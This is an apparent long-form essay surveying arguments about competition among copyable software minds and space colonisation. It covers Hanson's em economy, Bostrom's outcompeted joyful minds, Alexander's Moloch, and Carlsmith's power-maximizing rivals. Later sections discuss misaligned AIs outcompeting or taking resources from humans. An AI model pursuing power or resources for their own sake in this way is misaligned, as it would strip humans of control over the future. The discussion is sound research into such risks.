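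*Superintelligence 17*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, mentions a milder rule under which new minds get their resources from their makers rather than from a common fund. Lineages that copied themselves freely could then not draw on everyone else's resources. But their members would still be poor, and most minds would probably belong to these lineages because they would be the largest.

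Ordinary humans would lose all their jobs to ems but might still become rich. They would initially own the property from which the em economy grew, so anyone with shares or land could profit from its growth. People who had lived on wages alone might need charity or public support. Hanson hopes ems would leave human owners in peace for the same reasons workers today do not rob pensioners. Both groups would depend on the same laws, and ems would want those laws to protect their own retirement.

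Caplan replies that ems would live through millennia in one human year. He calculates that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance in each human year would be about 40%. This assumes that the risk stays the same in every generation, whereas a rule may become harder to break the longer it lasts. Still, the calculation shows that a peace that seemed secure by em standards should give humans little reassurance.

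### Hanson's defence

Hanson does not think this would be a bad world. Ems could be poor without suffering hunger, sickness, dirt or hard physical labour, and they would spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings. Poverty would be less shameful than in a rich society because most ems would be poor. Hanson also counts the enormous number of ems in the scenario's favour, if they find their lives worth living.

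Hanson also points out that near-subsistence incomes have been normal for almost all animals, for almost all humans until a few centuries ago, and for about a billion people today. *This is the Dream Time* (Hanson, 2009) argues that the present is the exception. Average incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations, and this cannot continue for ever. If income doubled only once a century, after a million years it would have grown by a factor of about 1 followed by 3,000 zeros. The number of atoms available in the galaxy is closer to 1 followed by 70 zeros. Some groups also have far more children than their neighbours. The Hutterites, a religious community, averaged nine per family for a century. Hanson expects such groups to outgrow the economy and bring income per person back to near subsistence unless strong central controls prevent it. He thinks these descendants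 would still be "basically happy".

Hanson calls the present a "dream time" because people are rich enough to act on false beliefs, and on values that do little for survival or reproduction, and still live long, comfortable lives. Poorer descendants would not be able to do this. If he is right, some of what people want to protect from competition is a habit of one unusually rich period. The calculation about atoms is a convincing argument that growth has a limit, but what happens to population depends on whether anyone restricts it, as Hanson concedes when he makes an exception for central controls.

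He also doubts that present values especially deserve to last. Farmers lived in ways that foragers despised, and industrial societies gave up many of the farmers' values. Hanson attributes such changes more to adaptation to new circumstances than to moral progress, which is how people tend to explain them. He expects ems to move back towards farmers' values because they will be poor, with more respect for honour, hierarchy, religion and work. He accepts that competition will keep changing what his descendants care about. He would not consider it a terrible future if, for example, they came to communicate by text and mostly lost interest in music.

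Hanson compares readers who reject such a future to parents who disown a child. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, a later part of the same reading guide, he asks them to look closely at the child's life before deciding. He says that if they still want to disown their descendants after that, he cannot be confident they are wrong.

### Whether willing copies settle the matter

Caplan thinks the appeal to history backfires, because parents would not feel better about a child's poverty if they were told that most animals and most of their ancestors had been just as poor. Alexander agrees with Hanson that modern life would have horrified earlier generations. He admits that his own values are provincial and arbitrary, but still wants to defend them. Past changes are weak evidence that the next one will be acceptable, because some, like the spread of farming, left people less healthy.

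The ems' own approval is weaker evidence because competition also selects for it. An employer who can fill a million jobs with copies of one person can look for someone who enjoys long hours and never complains. That person's contentment may be sincere, but it is weak evidence of how other people would feel in the same position.

Consent is also a difficulty, because the original gives it before the copy exists. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson suggests that employers would not have to select heavily for willingness if many people were ready to make low-wage copies. Another participant replies that someone with no concern for their copies could agree to make them with almost no assurances about their treatment. The copy would then wake up remembering having agreed, perhaps with a debt to repay. Hanson also argues that a low wage is not slavery, and that the typical poor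 person in history did not live like a slave. But a poor worker who quits can look for other work, go home or live off the land, while an em that quits must find another way to pay for its hardware or else slow down or stop.

Caplan also asks why employers would not threaten ems with pain. Hanson answers that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use such threats today, which suggests that they do not motivate skilled workers well. Caplan replies that employers avoid them because free workers would leave. Where workers could not leave, as in Stalin's Soviet Union, fear of execution motivated even nuclear scientists. Caplan's reply seems stronger, because how employers treat workers who can quit is weak evidence of how they would treat workers who cannot. Hanson does expect most ems to fear theft of their minds, since a thief could torture or enslave stolen copies. Ems' safety would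 therefore depend on enforceable rights, including a right to refuse copying, as well as on their productivity.

Alexander worries that control over ems could become much subtler. An employer might give part of an em's brain the equivalent of a strong stimulant, or control when the em feels rewarded. Such an em might never think, or want to think, about anything except its task. Hanson replies that Alexander, who writes long, careful essays while holding a demanding job as a psychiatrist, is just the sort of person an em economy would copy more or less unchanged. He doubts that workers who think only about their task would be the most productive in the early em era, but says he can't offer any assurances about the long term.

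*Superintelligence 18* summarises Bostrom's doubts that ems would be happy, even if nobody coerced or altered them. Ems would have no injuries, and selection would probably favour people who liked to work, but it is unclear whether happiness makes people work harder. Hanson notes that productive people tend to be happier today, but happiness may improve their work or success may make them happy. If happiness does not improve work, an em that gave it up would be no less employable, and competition would not preserve it. Bostrom fears that competition might not preserve consciousness either.

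## Bostrom's scenario in which minds that enjoy life are outcompeted

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how minds that enjoy life could die out without a war or an accident, in a civilisation that kept growing more intelligent and complex. Bostrom argues against what he calls the "Panglossian view", that evolution will probably keep producing better forms of life because it has done so until now. He thinks the past record proves little. If life had died out on 99.9% of the planets where it began, before intelligent observers evolved there, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on a long history of success, just as people on Earth do.

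Bostrom doesn't predict that minds which enjoy life will disappear, only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that they won't. His argument has four premises:

- People will be able to copy and edit minds that run as software.
- Some activities that people value use time and resources that a mind could spend on growth.
- Minds that give up those activities multiply faster.
- The growth continues, and nobody stops it, until the faster-growing minds hold almost everything.

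### Drudgery and outsourcing

In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", one of Bostrom's two versions of the outcome, the surviving minds are conscious but do only dull, repetitive work, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Humour, love, sport, art, friendship and parenthood helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that they will continue to help.

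The other version, "The Mindless Outsourcers", begins with uploads, which Hanson calls ems. An upload that seldom does its accounts might stop maintaining its own ability to do arithmetic and instead buy the service from a specialist. It might then hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and an executive module to run its life. Uploads that insisted on doing these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, would be less efficient and would lose out over time.

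What remained might be a network of modules with no whole minds in it. Bostrom compares it to a multinational company, which is very complex but is usually assumed to have no feelings beyond those of the people in it. A society made up only of such networks could be rich and technically advanced, but he calls it "uninhabited" because nobody would be there to benefit. He does not object to silicon replacing neurons, provided the machines are conscious and their welfare matters.

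The outsourcing might stop well short of this. A mathematics module may work properly only with a language module made to fit it. The most efficient unit could then be about the size of a human mind. Companies similarly buy some services and keep others in-house, because finding, instructing and checking an outside supplier has costs. Bostrom sees no compelling reason to expect that such limits on outsourcing would happen to preserve anything like a human mind.

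### Why present habits are weak evidence

People today do many things that leave them with fewer descendants. A man who wanted as many as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but hardly any men do. Bostrom takes this as a sign that human desires have not caught up with modern conditions. Slow human reproduction has also helped keep incomes up, whereas Bostrom thinks an upload population could double in days or less. A government that guaranteed every upload an income and let uploads copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt. Incomes would then fall towards subsistence, as in Hanson's economy.

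Play and art might still survive as a way of showing off. Biologists explain the peacock's tail as a signal that is hard to fake, because only a healthy bird can grow one. A good joke or an expensive party may work similarly among people. Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on this. First, much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. Second, uploads might have easier ways to prove their qualities, just as a bank checks a borrower's financial statements rather than looking for a Rolex. Third, a display that uses up resources need not have any value in itself. At ceremonies held by the Kwakiutl people of the Pacific Northwest, for example, rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth.

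This last reason seems the strongest. Even if competition always rewarded some kind of extravagance, nothing would ensure that it rewarded music rather than burning blankets.

### What Alexander adds

Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) takes its title from a poem by Allen Ginsberg that names an ancient god of child sacrifice as the force behind prisons, asylums and wars. Alexander attributes the persistence of arrangements that everybody hates to what he calls a multipolar trap. Competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value. Those who do so prosper, and the rest must follow or disappear. In the end everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but what they sacrificed is gone.

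One of his examples is an island where the first rats have so much food that they spend their days composing works of art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, so its members die at a slightly lower rate than the other rats in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that revived it would soon die out.

Other traps in the essay involve no selection. Countries in an arms race may all survive it, but each pays for missiles because its neighbours do. Such negative-sum competition leaves every participant worse off than an agreement they could all have accepted. In Bostrom's scenario, foresight alone can cause these losses. He notes that a power which expected its pleasures to make it fall behind might cut back on them long before any rival overtook it.

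Alexander also explains why the process has not gone further already. He lists four restraints:

- Resources are sometimes so plentiful that competitors can afford waste.
- Bodies have limits, so an employer who never let workers sleep would get less work out of them.
- Companies and politicians usually have to satisfy customers, workers and voters in order to win.
- People can coordinate, through laws, customs and governments.

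Alexander expects technology to weaken at least the first three of these restraints. Copying minds would use up any surplus. Technology could also remove bodily limits, as with Hanson's hour-long copies, which never need to sleep. The link between winning and satisfying people is also fragile. Alexander imagines coffee plantations discovering a pesticide that raises yields but makes customers ill without their knowing the cause. Competition would then push every plantation to use it. If robots later did all the work, owners would no longer have to satisfy workers either.

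Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, quotes the pesticide passage to show how gloomy this way of thinking can become. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, another reply, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and argues that niceness could win if they were only 95% selfish. A little goodwill can hold together an agreement that everyone prefers, and most real agreements depend on some. But selection can change how much goodwill a population has. If minds with 5% goodwill spread more slowly than minds with none, the average would fall.

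In *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, Hanson treats the fear as a habit inherited from foragers, who relied on shared norms to keep dangerous competition out of a small band. That may well explain why the idea comes so easily to people, but it doesn't establish whether the danger is real.

### How a small advantage spreads

Suppose that lean minds, which do nothing but work, make up 1% of a population, and playful minds make up the rest. In each round of copying, the number of lean minds grows by 1% more than the number of playful ones. At the start there is one lean mind for every 99 playful ones, and each round multiplies that ratio by 1.01. For lean minds to reach 99% of the population, the ratio has to go from 1/99 to 99, an increase of 99 × 99 = 9,801 times. The number of rounds *n* satisfies

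1.01ⁿ = 9,801, so *n* = ln 9,801 ÷ ln 1.01 ≈ 924.

The lean minds spread slowly at first, making up only about 7% of the population after 200 rounds and reaching half after 462. If a round were a human generation of 25 years, the whole change would take about 23,000 years, and people would have plenty of time to notice and respond. If a round were a day, the change would take two and a half years.

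The size of the advantage affects only the speed of the change, which takes about 9,200 rounds if the advantage is 0.1%. A sacrifice too small for anyone to notice could therefore decide which minds prevail, provided the advantage lasted and copies inherited it.

Children don't always keep their parents' convictions, as another of Alexander's examples shows. Some members of the Quiverfull movement, Christians who try to have as many children as possible, have calculated how soon they could outnumber everyone else. If they start at 2% of the population and have eight children per couple while others have two, they become a majority in three generations. But by the movement's own account, about 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. If that figure held for Quiverfull families, each couple would raise only 1.6 children who stayed, too few to replace the parents. Copying minds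 would remove this safeguard, at least at first, because a copy starts with all the convictions of the original.

Like Lewontin's slower bacteria, playful minds could become a smaller share of the population without falling in number. Suppose they grow by 2% a round and the lean ones by just over 3%, which preserves the 1% advantage. After 924 rounds there are about 88 million times as many playful minds as at the start, but they make up only 1% of the population. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the lean minds have taken resources that could have supported many more good lives. Readers who don't see failing to create happy lives as a loss may find it much less troubling.

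There is more reason to worry about what happens when growth ends. If the total population can no longer rise, every lean mind added must displace a playful one, unless property rights prevent it. Bostrom doubts that playful minds could defend their property forever against rivals that had become far more powerful.

### When an advantage wears out

All of these results assume that lean minds keep their advantage however common they become. Suppose instead that the advantage is

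0.01 × (1 − 2*q*),

where *q* is the lean minds' share of the population. When they are rare, they grow almost 1% faster than playful minds. At a share of a quarter their advantage is 0.5%, and at a half it is zero. If some accident pushed their share up to three-quarters, they would grow 0.5% more slowly than the playful minds and fall back. The population therefore settles at half and half. Starting from 1%, the lean minds take about 1,100 rounds to reach 49%, and they never take over.

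Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because a type's success depends on how common it is. It could arise among software minds if lean ones were best at routine work and playful ones at invention. As lean minds multiplied, routine work would become cheap and inventors would be harder to find, so inventors' pay would rise.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge used this idea to answer Alexander in a December 2025 talk, which he posted the following month. He pointed out that the oceans contain many kinds of plankton. On a simple reading of Alexander, a single super-plankton should have replaced all the others, because plankton float in nearly uniform water, live off the same sunlight and compete about as harshly as any organisms do. Millidge explains the variety partly by limited energy, since an organism that uses more on one ability has less for the rest. A species that spreads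 also creates opportunities for others, including those that specialise in exploiting it.

This is a good objection to the claim that competition must make everything alike, but it gives less reason to think that any particular way of life would survive. An advantage can shrink without disappearing. If the formula were 0.01 × (1 − 0.8*q*), lean minds would still grow 0.2% faster when they were almost the whole population, and the playful ones would eventually die out, but more slowly. Variety also doesn't guarantee that anything valuable survives. An economy could support thousands of kinds of specialised mind, none of which enjoyed anything.

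### Whether competition made human values

Millidge also claims, more ambitiously, that competition produced human values. People evolved under the same harsh conditions that are supposed to destroy what they care about, so he concludes that something must be wrong with the theory. Affection and friendship brought help in hard times. Play and curiosity led animals to explore and learn. Anger and envy made them punish cheats and resist anyone who was becoming too powerful. Societies later turned these drives into ideas such as justice, duty and honour, which allowed large groups to work together.

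He accepts that competition does this only under certain conditions. The competitors must be roughly equal in power, so that several of them together can restrain any one. They must deal with each other repeatedly and remember who cheated, so that a good reputation is worth having, and they must be able to gain from trade. They must also have limited foresight. A person who can't work out every consequence of a theft does well to follow the rule "never steal" and to feel bound by it, but a mind that could calculate exactly when stealing would benefit it wouldn't need the rule.

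Millidge doubts that AIs will meet all of these conditions. The gaps in power between them may be very large. Two AIs that each want only one thing may find less to trade than two people with many interests. The AIs might also merge, which would leave no separate parties to bargain. Sufficiently clever AIs might cooperate forever without developing values in the moral philosopher's sense, because each would keep recalculating whether to cheat.

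In the discussion after the talk, Millidge accepted that competition can produce goodness but doesn't always do so, and that cooperation between AIs need not include humans. A reader answered that competition seemed to have produced goodness among humans of similar power, but pointed to what humans have done to other animals. Many farm animals are capable of affection and play, but this has not saved them, because they can't retaliate or choose to deal with someone else. People who shared the world with much more capable AIs might be in a similar position.

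Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reach a related conclusion with a mathematical model. In their model, helping humans in general gives an AI lineage no advantage, because rival lineages share the benefits without helping. Selection favours helpfulness only if humans direct their support to the systems that help them, and only while those systems still need that support.

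Another objection to Millidge is that friendly behaviour is not the same as friendship. Some people care about their friends for the friends' own sake, while others stay friends because it is useful. A strategic mind can drop a habit as soon as it stops being useful, much as children stop asking their parents for lifts once they can drive. Companies already build reputations and keep agreements, but hardly anyone would think that a world containing only companies was worth having.

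The objection seems right about what matters, but it may underrate what evolution achieved. People who care about their friends make more reliable allies than people who are always calculating, so real affection could spread because it was useful. That depends on others being able to tell affection from calculation, and on affection taking fewer resources than other ways of becoming reliable. AIs that could inspect each other's workings might get the same reliability from a contract or verified code.

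### Competing now and enjoying life later

Minds that value play might avoid having to choose between play and growth by postponing play. A mind that saw the competition coming could work as hard as a rival that never plays, then enjoy itself once the contest was over. Its ultimate values would then not affect how fast it grew, so selection would not favor minds with different values.

For this to work, the mind must still want to enjoy itself when the time comes, and so must all its copies and successors. Bostrom expects uploads to make copying errors negligible by checking each copy against the original before running it. But minds also change as they learn, acquire new abilities and combine with modules from elsewhere, and these changes are much harder to predict. He suggests a safety pact, in which an upload appoints an unmodified copy of itself as an overseer with the power to reverse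 any change the copy thinks is for the worse.

If precautions like this required one overseer for every hundred working copies, they would add about 1% to the cost of running the copies, which is as large as the advantage in the earlier example. A rival that didn't care what its successors valued could do without overseers and try untested designs more freely. Selection might therefore favour indifference about the future even among minds that were equally hard-working today.

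The contest also has to end, because if some rival is always growing, a mind that keeps postponing its pleasures behaves exactly like one that has none. Bostrom thinks it could end in an alliance whose members could verifiably bind themselves never to change sides. Some minds that enjoyed life might bargain their way into the winning alliance and be safe from then on, but they would first have to survive the struggle, which would probably waste a great deal.

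### The premise that carries the most weight

Copying and editing are the easiest part of the argument to accept, because developers already copy and alter AI models. The process could therefore begin without uploads. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a reason to doubt that such systems would compete as organisms do. Living things have to keep themselves alive and have evolved drives that help them do it. He argues that language models have no urge to preserve themselves or compete for resources, because they produce outputs for people and get their goals from users' prompts.

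This is reassuring about what present systems want, but selection can act on things that want nothing, such as Lewontin's bacteria. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats benchmark scores as a selection pressure because they influence which models companies deploy and fund. In the experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), competing AI agents developed undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward.

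Many valued activities, such as dancing, use time or other resources, but nobody knows whether the most important one, consciousness, does. Competition will preserve consciousness if it comes automatically with the kind of thinking that wins contests, but will select against it if it requires extra resources. Bostrom's case for an uninhabited society depends on the second possibility, for which he offers no direct evidence.

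An activity that uses time or resources may give back at least as much as it uses, as rest breaks did for some of Hanson's ems. The argument therefore depends most on the claim that minds without these activities grow faster. For Bostrom's result to follow, giving up play, trust or affection must bring a net gain even after all their indirect benefits are counted, and it must still do so when nearly everyone has given them up. An advantage of 0.1 per cent is enough if it never runs out, but an advantage of 1 per cent is not enough if it falls to zero at the halfway point.

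No one can measure that advantage for minds that do not yet exist. Bostrom says there is no strong reason either to assume or to reject a future in which competition favours joyless minds. Millidge's examples make it less likely that every valued trait would be a handicap, but they come from creatures that could not redesign themselves. Their cooperation had to evolve from drives that animals already had. Engineers, or minds that edit themselves, could try to replace each drive with the substitute that uses the fewest resources. This makes it more likely that at least some of what people value would use resources without giving any competitive advantage.

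The last premise, that nobody stops the growth, differs from the others because people could make it false. Bostrom's remedy is a singleton that changes which kinds of mind prosper. He doubts that the market would protect playful minds without one. Even if a million people wanted such minds to exist in the distant future, each would see that a single contribution made almost no difference and would spend the money on something else. A country that acted alone to protect them would face the same problem on a larger scale, since its neighbours could put everything into growth.

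## The race to settle space

Neighbours who put everything into growth would have the most room to grow in space. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) modelled what would happen if many independent groups of colonists spread outwards for a very long time. Hanson mainly wanted to explain why astronomers see so much unused material and no sign of aliens, but he thought the model might also describe humanity's descendants.

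Hanson's colonists travel in ships called "seeds" between "oases", such as stars. A seed that lands starts a colony, which grows for a while and then spends its resources launching more seeds. The first to land at an empty oasis gets it, because Hanson doubts that anyone could enforce claims against ships moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. The colonists' values differ or can change, and each colony acts on its own.

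On average, a colony delivers

*G* = *R* ÷ (*C* × *A*)

seeds to the next region, where *R* is what it can spend, *C* is the cost of each seed and *A* is the number that must set out for one to survive the trip. If *G* is above 1 at the frontier, colonists there have growth to spare. Some can trade it for speed, for example by leaving before their colony has finished growing, and their descendants become the new frontier. This continues until *G* is exactly 1. A colony that launches a million seeds can then expect only one to survive.

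Colonists would also devote enormous resources to making their seed ships tougher. If dust and radiation destroy ships at a steady rate per light year, halving that rate raises a one-in-a-trillion chance of arriving to one in a million. That improvement would justify using up to a million times as many resources on each ship.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Resources that can't support fast growth stay unused. Colonists who fall behind the frontier still have their ancestors' priorities, so they hurry after it instead of building civilisations that last. Slower colonists with other aims might follow and live on what remains. A second wave moving at 79% of the first one's speed would cover about half as much volume in the same time, since 0.79³ is about 0.49.

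### Two racers and a treaty

A much simpler race shows why colonists might burn resources they would rather keep. Suppose civilisations A and B are competing for 100 galaxies, and each wants as much as possible left afterwards. Each can cruise, which burns almost nothing, or sprint, which burns 40% of the resources it claims. If both choose the same speed, each claims 50 galaxies. If only one sprints, it claims 90 and the other claims 10. The table gives what each has left, in galaxies.

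| | B cruises | B sprints |
|---|---|---|
| **A cruises** | A keeps 50, B keeps 50 | A keeps 10, B keeps 54 |
| **A sprints** | A keeps 54, B keeps 10 | A keeps 30, B keeps 30 |

Whatever B does, A keeps more by sprinting, and the same is true for B. So both sprint, and they use up 40 galaxies' worth of resources, but the border between them ends up where it would have been if both had cruised.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used Hanson's race as an example of negative-sum competition in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* The remedy is for A and B to agree that both will cruise. Each then gains 20 galaxies, and neither wanted the burning for its own sake. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such cases because better technology may help rivals make promises that others can trust.

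Someone would still have to deal with cheats. In a 1998 email exchange about his model, Hanson warned that the resources needed to catch colonists who slipped ahead of an agreed pace would grow roughly exponentially with their head start, and the computer engineer Wei Dai thought the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area. In the table, a cheat gains only 4 galaxies, so a small penalty would be enough to deter cheating if anyone could impose it. But the victim loses 40, which is a strong reason not to rely on a treaty that nobody can enforce.

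### A rival that wants the burning

The treaty works because A and B both want something left over. Carlsmith worries more about power-maximizers, agents that want growth and resources for their own sake. He called them "locusts" for most of the talk, then regretted the word because it implied they were pests.

Suppose B is a power-maximizer that wants to consume resources as fast as possible. B then values the consumption that A counts as waste. B burns 20 galaxies' worth of resources during the race if both sprint, and 36 if it sprints alone. Under the treaty it burns nothing, which is its worst possible result, so A has no reason to expect B to sign the treaty or to keep its promise if it did.

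If B were a milder power-maximizer that cared only about how many galaxies it held, it might agree to a deal. If A offered B 60 galaxies in return for cruising, B would hold ten more than if both sprinted, and A would keep 40 instead of 30. Carlsmith's example excludes this bargain by making rapid consumption part of what the rival wants. Real rivals could fall anywhere between these two, so it would be worth finding out what they would accept before giving up on a deal.

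Without a treaty, A can still copy its rival. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, supposed that a similarly sized group of humans could do something analogous to whatever an AI with the wrong goals did to gain influence over the long-run future, and gain about as much. Carlsmith gives the example of a utilitarian competing with an AI that wants only paperclips. The two can behave identically until the end, when the utilitarian builds happy minds and the AI builds paperclips. In the table, A sprints because B does, and although the race uses up resources, A still claims half the galaxies.

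This fails if B has an option that A could copy but wouldn't want to. Suppose either side can also go all out, which claims 80 galaxies against a sprinter or 95 against a cruiser but burns 90% of them. If B goes all out, A keeps 5 galaxies by cruising, 12 by sprinting and 5 by going all out too. Sprinting is A's best choice, yet B still claims four-fifths of the galaxies. Two civilisations that wanted something left over would never go all out against each other, because a sprinter that switched would keep 8 galaxies instead of 30.

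Carlsmith therefore thinks people should distinguish the two problems more clearly than Alexander's essay on Moloch does. Agreement can fix negative-sum competition, because everyone involved would prefer the alternative, but it can't fix a contest in which one side has an advantage because it doesn't mind the damage.

Hanson's own model contains both problems. The first colonists might regret the burning, but selection at the frontier favours those who value whatever keeps them in front. After enough generations, the civilisations in the table would both be power-maximizers, with no regrets to motivate a treaty. Carlsmith sees a similar pressure wherever agents that value power for itself do slightly better than agents that value it as a means. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the mix of "personalities" in space would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.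 If he is right, a treaty would have to come early, while most colonists still wanted one.

### How much speed the burning buys

The all-out option assumes that burning nearly everything makes colonists much faster, which may be false. Carl Shulman argued on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) that colonists who want happy societies could race almost as fast as colonists who want only to expand. Both would need ships carrying an AI, star charts and a huge library of technical knowledge. An instruction to build happy societies after the race might add a billionth to that data and slow the ship by a trillionth. Over ten billion light years, it would fall a hundredth of a light year behind.

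Such a small handicap matters only if the race lasts long enough. If two groups start *s* light years apart and one is slower by a fraction *d*, the faster group surrounds the slower one after about *s* ÷ *d* light years. If they start ten light years apart, a handicap of a trillionth is harmless, because the slower group could travel ten trillion light years before it was surrounded, and the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond some billions of light years out of reach. But Carlsmith imagines power-maximizers burning a galaxy to travel 1% faster. From the same start, they would surround the slower group after about 1,000 light years, a hundredth of the width of the Milky Way.

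Carlsmith mentions that some people are optimistic because everyone would soon reach top speed. That helps only if the remaining differences in speed are extremely small. A speed advantage of 0.01% would still shut out the slower group after 100,000 light years. Groups that started in different galaxies could tolerate larger differences.

Shulman accepts that colonists who want happy societies would also burn resources for any noticeable gain in speed, because they would end up with more. They would stop once few empty galaxies remained. Power-maximizers would go on, perhaps taking apart whole clusters of galaxies to help distant colonists travel a trillionth faster. Hanson agreed in a comment that patient colonists could keep much of what they won, but said the plan needed "a lot of foresight and self-control". Another reader replied that engineers could build self-control into a probe much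 more easily than find it in a person.

### Honesty, frailty and caution

Power-maximizers are Carlsmith's clearest example, but he thinks good values might be a handicap in other ways too. He assumes here that engineers can already make AI systems pursue exactly the goals people give them.

Scruples are one handicap, because a rival may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when good agents are not. The repeated dealings that make a good reputation worth having would be rare between civilisations millions of light years apart. The most competitive strategy might also involve exploitation or tyranny, which good agents could copy only by doing what they most wanted to prevent. People sometimes reply that free societies have outcompeted dictatorships, but Carlsmith points out that this record covers about a hundred years and only a few of the possible ways to organise a society.

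Biological humans also need protection, but their weakness need not make their values less influential. In Carlsmith's example, parents who hire a security guard still decide what the guard protects. AI systems could protect humanity in the same way, but they would have to spend resources on it. A rival with no fragile population to defend would not need to spend those resources, and its enemies would have nobody to take hostage. A rival that was indifferent to its successors' values would also save the resources needed for safeguards such as Bostrom's overseers.

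An agent that stops to ask whether its plans cause suffering may also lose ground to one that doesn't. According to a comment on Carlsmith's talk, a race to launch probes would put anyone who wanted time to reflect at a disadvantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while human deliberation would speed up much less. It lists races to grab resources beyond Earth among the resulting problems, and such a race could begin before people had decided what they wanted from it.

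Wei Dai raises a related objection in the discussion of Christiano's essay. Copying a strategy requires understanding it, and humans may fail to understand the subtler plans of an advanced AI. If their own AI systems defer to their mistakes, those systems will do worse than rivals that don't. Christiano shares some of this concern, and worries that people may hand their resources to an AI with different goals because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time.

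Bad agents could have these handicaps too. A cruel regime might have taboos, frail citizens and a fear of change. When a questioner raised this, Carlsmith admitted that his argument was a little unfair, because it lets him choose whichever rival would do best. It would be surprising if good values could compete equally well with every possible rival, but the actual rivals may not include the most dangerous ones. Rivals also can't be put in a single ranking. Carlsmith gave the example of a shark, which beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land.

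### Attack and defence between galaxies

How much any of these handicaps matters depends on whether settlers can hold what they reach. If defence is easy, the contest ends when somebody claims the last empty galaxy, and a civilisation that claimed 12 galaxies keeps them. The race would then resemble a bounded contest in which distance, rather than an authority, limited how much a loser could lose. If attack is easy, a civilisation that spent its resources on art or leisure might lose everything to one that spent them on weapons.

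Millidge argues in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that defenders have the advantage, though he stresses that he is not a physicist. An attacker could fire an enormously powerful laser, which would arrive without warning. But an attacker in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit a planet on a predictable orbit, but not a small habitat that kept changing course. A civilisation spread across billions of such habitats would be very hard to destroy.

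Missiles can steer towards a moving target, but defenders can see them coming because they travel slower than light. A missile travelling from Andromeda at 90% of the speed of light would take about 2.8 million years, and the light from its launch would arrive about 280,000 years before the missile. Defenders could deflect it without destroying it by heating one side with lasers, so that the vaporising surface pushes it slightly off course.

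Invasion ships must also stop when they arrive. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) reprints, Millidge explains that they must carry their own braking fuel, which the attacker must accelerate along with the ship. If stopping one tonne of ship takes nine tonnes of fuel, the attacker has to launch ten tonnes to deliver one. Peaceful settlers also need braking fuel, but they don't have to slow down under fire.

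*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned physics review, accepts that Millidge's conclusion may hold but rejects several of his steps. For example, he suggests sheltering habitats behind a giant black hole, but its gravity would focus light there. The warning time also shrinks quickly as missiles get faster. At 99% of the speed of light, it would be about 25,000 years instead of 280,000. A reader of Carlsmith's talk notes that the most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge, in which case defenders would have to give them up to stay safe.

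Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, also expects conquest to take far more resources than settling empty places. But he warns that an arms race diverts resources from a civilisation's real goals even if nobody wins. Carlsmith shares this concern because power-maximizers might enjoy building weapons and have no interest in arms control. The philosopher Émile Torres argues that colonising space would lead to frequent and devastating wars. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this "Hobbesian" picture largely flawed and sees a greater danger in delaying settlement.

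A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defence has the advantage over attack at about 80%, and concludes that leaving power-maximizers completely unrestrained might lose only about 20% of the future's value. That estimate follows if they do almost no harm when defence has the advantage and take nearly everything when attack does.

That first condition is doubtful, because defence protects only what a civilisation has already reached. In the all-out race, A ends up with a fifth of the galaxies even if nobody attacks it. To get a loss as small as 20%, the commenter must also assume that power-maximizers gain little in the race to settle. The estimate also leaves out some kinds of destruction. The same commenter thinks it about 40% likely that advanced agents could trigger something like "vacuum decay", a collapse of space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and that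 no defence could stop.

Strong defence would also protect a civilisation that tortured its inhabitants, because its neighbours could not easily invade to stop it. In Przeworski's account, losing parties can restrain the winners by threatening to fight, but a power-maximizer behind millions of light years of empty space would have little to fear from such threats. Strong defence therefore makes rivalry safer for those who hold territory and want to be left alone, but not for anyone living under a bad ruler.

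### Life among power-maximizers

It is less clear how bad a universe full of power-maximizers would be. Carlsmith doesn't think they would have to resemble a mindless "grey goo" that turns everything into copies of itself. They would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit other clever agents, so they would probably keep learning and becoming more intelligent. A questioner suggested that a superintelligence might instead release a simple blight in each galaxy it reached. Carlsmith accepted this was possible but thought strong competition would eventually reward intelligence.

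Like Bostrom, Carlsmith leaves open whether they would be conscious, but he thinks any mind that can model itself and reflect on its own thoughts might be. He is less hopeful that they would feel pleasure, although agents that pursue goals might feel something when they succeed. He expects some cooperation where it benefits them, but not much kindness towards the weak. Some people find beauty in anything that works well, but he remarks that missiles "are not actually that beautiful".

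Such a universe would still have war, but it might also be more varied than one full of paperclips. Like Millidge's plankton, competitors might keep adapting to one another without any single strategy winning for good. Carlsmith suggests that people might view this universe much as they view nature, which some admire and others find horrifying.

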